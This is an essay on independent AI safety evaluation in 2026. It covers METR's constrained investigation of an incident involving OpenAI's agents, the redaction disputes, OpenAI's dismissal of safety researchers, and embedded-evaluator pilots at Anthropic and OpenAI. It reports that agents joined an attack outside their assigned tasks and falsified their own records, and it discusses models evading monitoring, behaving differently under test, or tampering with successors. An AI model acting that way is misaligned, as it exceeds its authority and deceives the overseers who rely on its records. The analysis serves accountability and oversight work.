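METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The agents' reasoning is the best evidence of what they intended, but METR was sometimes unsure what the excerpts meant. METR left out one passage that was not among the thirty because it did not understand the passage well enough to paraphrase it.

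OpenAI also redacted some numbers, some context about how the main model was trained and used, and part of a calculation. METR had estimated that 7.5% of the agents' running time was missing from its data because of technical resets. METR considered this figure too high and put the lost activity at 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers cannot check the correction.

OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and METR edited the Hugging Face report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. In its reports of November 2025 and June 2026, METR had specifically denied changing the tone after OpenAI's review. The Hugging Face report's earlier drafts are private, so outsiders cannot tell which passages, if any, became milder.

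METR also worried that its report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. This is direct evidence that an evaluator's dependence on future cooperation can affect what it writes, although METR did not say which passages were affected.

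### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that a report produced on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI could limit the questions, cut the text, stop supplying credits and decline to invite METR back. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit. He asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested. He also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He thought the posts suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

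METR's timeline partly answers his question about refusals. After the first visit, METR gave OpenAI a detailed proposal for more data, which would help METR check that it had seen all the relevant activity. METR was willing to continue without the data if it could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take too long to assemble.

METR then found that its roughly 285 transcripts probably contained only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated the share at about 30%. It invited METR back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. To check the larger collection, METR took 100 random messages between agents, looked for the exact action that had produced each one, and found 93 of those actions.

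The return visits greatly improved the report. The investigators learned only on the third that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which they found in at least 96 transcripts. METR published this and other findings that reflected badly on OpenAI's models, including that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

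METR considered the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. It was also open about the limits. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, repeated the main exclusions for readers who might see only a summary. He added that OpenAI had drawn on the investigation for its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication. OpenAI had commented on several drafts of the investigators' report.

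The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the scope of the investigation and had considerable power over the report's text. But nothing METR has disclosed suggests that OpenAI removed or reversed a conclusion, and the company twice provided evidence that made the findings more serious. Readers can trust the report on the questions it answers, but it cannot show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or that the incident was isolated, because METR had agreed not to investigate either.

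This matters when a company cites such a report in its own defence. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI about several security incidents and requested its logs. OpenAI's reply of August 31 referred him to the METR and Redwood assessment, among other documents. Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

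Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR.

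On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

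The other two cases had less to do with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. Balesni had been working with people outside the company on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

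OpenAI rejected this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company as saying that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

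OpenAI has not publicly said which rules Korbak broke or what he told METR. Both accounts could be partly true, since he might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing his job in good faith, especially if the rules were still changing. No one has shown that the disputed communication affected METR's report, or that other employees have become more guarded with outside evaluators, as the three feared. METR relied on interviews with OpenAI's researchers to understand the data, and no contract can make staff speak freely if they think they might lose their jobs for it.

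## Evaluators embedded inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026. In September the heads of several AI companies called for a longer-term arrangement using embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading company give them "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its rivals did. On September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same,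 according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside AI companies. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor while the company is using it only internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs, and tests of the finished model cannot show this. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

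### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which brings together outside evaluators, responded on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for evaluators, among them the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and a member of METR's policy staff. These signatories were partly asking for better terms for themselves, although everyone signed in a personal capacity.

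The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should have full editorial control over a report's conclusions and wording, no significant other business with the companies, and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements among themselves or with the company's staff. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They should also have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

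The transparency condition would have companies limit the scope of NDAs and let evaluators speak promptly and freely to the company's board. Evaluators could publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a "time-limited redaction process". The company could use that process only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

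This is much narrower than the contracts OpenAI published in 2025, which treated any non-public information about its business as confidential. The letter does not list embarrassment as a reason for cutting material. The time limit matters because without one, a company could delay a report until the model it covered was out of date. However, "intellectual property" can cover almost anything about how a company trains a model, and the letter does not name anyone to settle disputes over whether a cut qualifies.

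The signatories cited AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, as an example of terms to build on. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of its clauses. The company under evaluation must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. A checklist includes whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were early adopters of the standard.

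AEF-1 sets a minimum, while *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An evaluator could therefore satisfy AEF-1 in a short pilot but provide only low assurance. The ongoing access that Amodei described would be closer to the top.

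### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

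Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. In June, by contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company does not make all safety-relevant information public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

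### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR published its first major report from this work on November 5. The work had begun on August 12, before Amodei's pledge, so the report only partly tests the new arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

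METR examined how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. These findings are serious because a company whose models speed up the development of their successors may have less time to notice and fix problems.

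Readers can examine part of METR's reasoning. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing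 what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to a rival. Still, the redactions are a serious loss for readers. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they have to rely on METR's judgment.

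A companion report gives better evidence of METR's freedom to disagree. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

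METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could compare the public and private versions of the report only because it had access to the private one, and Anthropic did not stop it from publishing the comparison.

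METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic before the new arrangement. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on September 22. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported that companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

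The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
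| Publication | METR publishes, with no Anthropic veto over its conclusions | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing about internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information | How redactions and refused attestations affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

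Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

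If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also contact the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users far more often than any released one, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. This restriction is serious because the danger from internal models was one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators.

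METR has more freedom within a limited area. According to the OpenAI text that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR will set its own priorities and can test versions of the model from different stages of the run. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models for bad behaviour.

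Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some findings.

### How a conversation could become a published finding

Under its agreement, Apollo may publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

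Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was off for three days in November while AI agents kept working inside OpenAI. The gap would be relevant to one of the claims Apollo is assessing, that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Apollo can report the gap if OpenAI attests to it, although OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential details. Apollo could also check the monitoring records, and it would not need an attestation if it found three empty days.

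If Apollo cannot access the records and OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo cannot report that the monitor was off. It can publish that OpenAI declined to attest and explain that, as a result, it cannot draw a firm conclusion about internal use. Readers would know that something relevant was missing, but would probably not guess what.

The conversation might also never happen. Evaluators may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with anyone else who approaches them. An engineer with bad news might not want the company involved, particularly after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who said he was fired over his communication with METR.

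The case for attestation is reasonable. Engineers misremember and pass on rumours, and a company should have a chance to correct a mistake before an outsider publishes it. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The rule's weakness is that the company a finding might harm also decides whether to confirm it.

### Why the right to report refusals matters

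OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the agreement as an "essential part" of the pilot. Without that explanation, readers could not interpret a reassuring result. A finding of no subversion would be strong evidence if Apollo had searched all the relevant training records, but much weaker if OpenAI had refused to provide half of them.

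The right to report refusals also gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse a request, but the refusal will appear in the report.

This helps readers judge how much to trust a report, but it does not give them the missing evidence. METR's November assessment used the same approach. Its readers know that Anthropic cut most of the best evidence, but they cannot check what that evidence showed. They also cannot easily tell whether a refusal protects a trade secret or hides a failure.

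### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

At least one of the OpenAI pilots falls well short of the access Altman promised, according to the evaluators. Transluce said that its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, which she thinks helps evaluators find their blind spots. She also said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

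Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work that nobody was forcing it to allow, but he thought it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He hoped the company was using the pilots as a step towards fuller access.

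OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Starting small is sensible when a company is letting outsiders handle its most valuable secrets, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader access in early 2027. But the point about standards is weak, because AEF-1 already existed and the Forum had published its conditions for embedded evaluators two months earlier. Neither was binding, but OpenAI could have adopted them. Altman had also promised employee-like access, which Transluce doesn't have.

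### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Other critics doubt the evaluators themselves. Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it had too few staff, close social ties to the industry and only as much authority as Anthropic chose to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to withdraw.

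METR's November reports are some evidence against this, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. The objection about authority still applies, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

Bak-Coleman made a more detailed case against AEF-1 on December 3, using the example of an invented evaluator who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to evaluate it. An investor in the company also funds the evaluator's organisation through a charity. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that a critical report would lose him both the job and any future invitation, and he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

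His strongest point is that the checklist's question about jobs covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the company, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about recent ties, and *PNAS* counts any from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". He also found that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's recent job.

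Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR did tell its readers. AEF-1 also generally requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, which should cover job negotiations even without a specific question. But each evaluator decides what is relevant, and the missing disclosure about the former OpenAI employee shows how easily people can overlook a conflict. The Forum could fix this by asking about past employment, consulting and job offers over a fixed period. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots already include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

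He also objected that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but its rule does not mention investors, who may have just as much money at stake. AI companies can also have financial interests in evaluators. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, has now made it one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire because of it.

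An evaluator's hope of future access is the hardest problem to solve with a disclosure form, because an evaluator that discloses this hope will still have it while writing. METR has acknowledged that concern about discouraging future investigations affected some of its decisions in the Hugging Face report. The Forum's letter calls for protection from lawsuits and for secure funding, but it doesn't ask companies to guarantee that evaluators who criticize them will be given access again.

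After an earlier post, people involved in the Forum's work referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which prompted this critique. Transluce will soon face the problem he describes, because it will write its report on a six-week pilot while negotiating the details of the broader access that OpenAI has said it intends to provide next.
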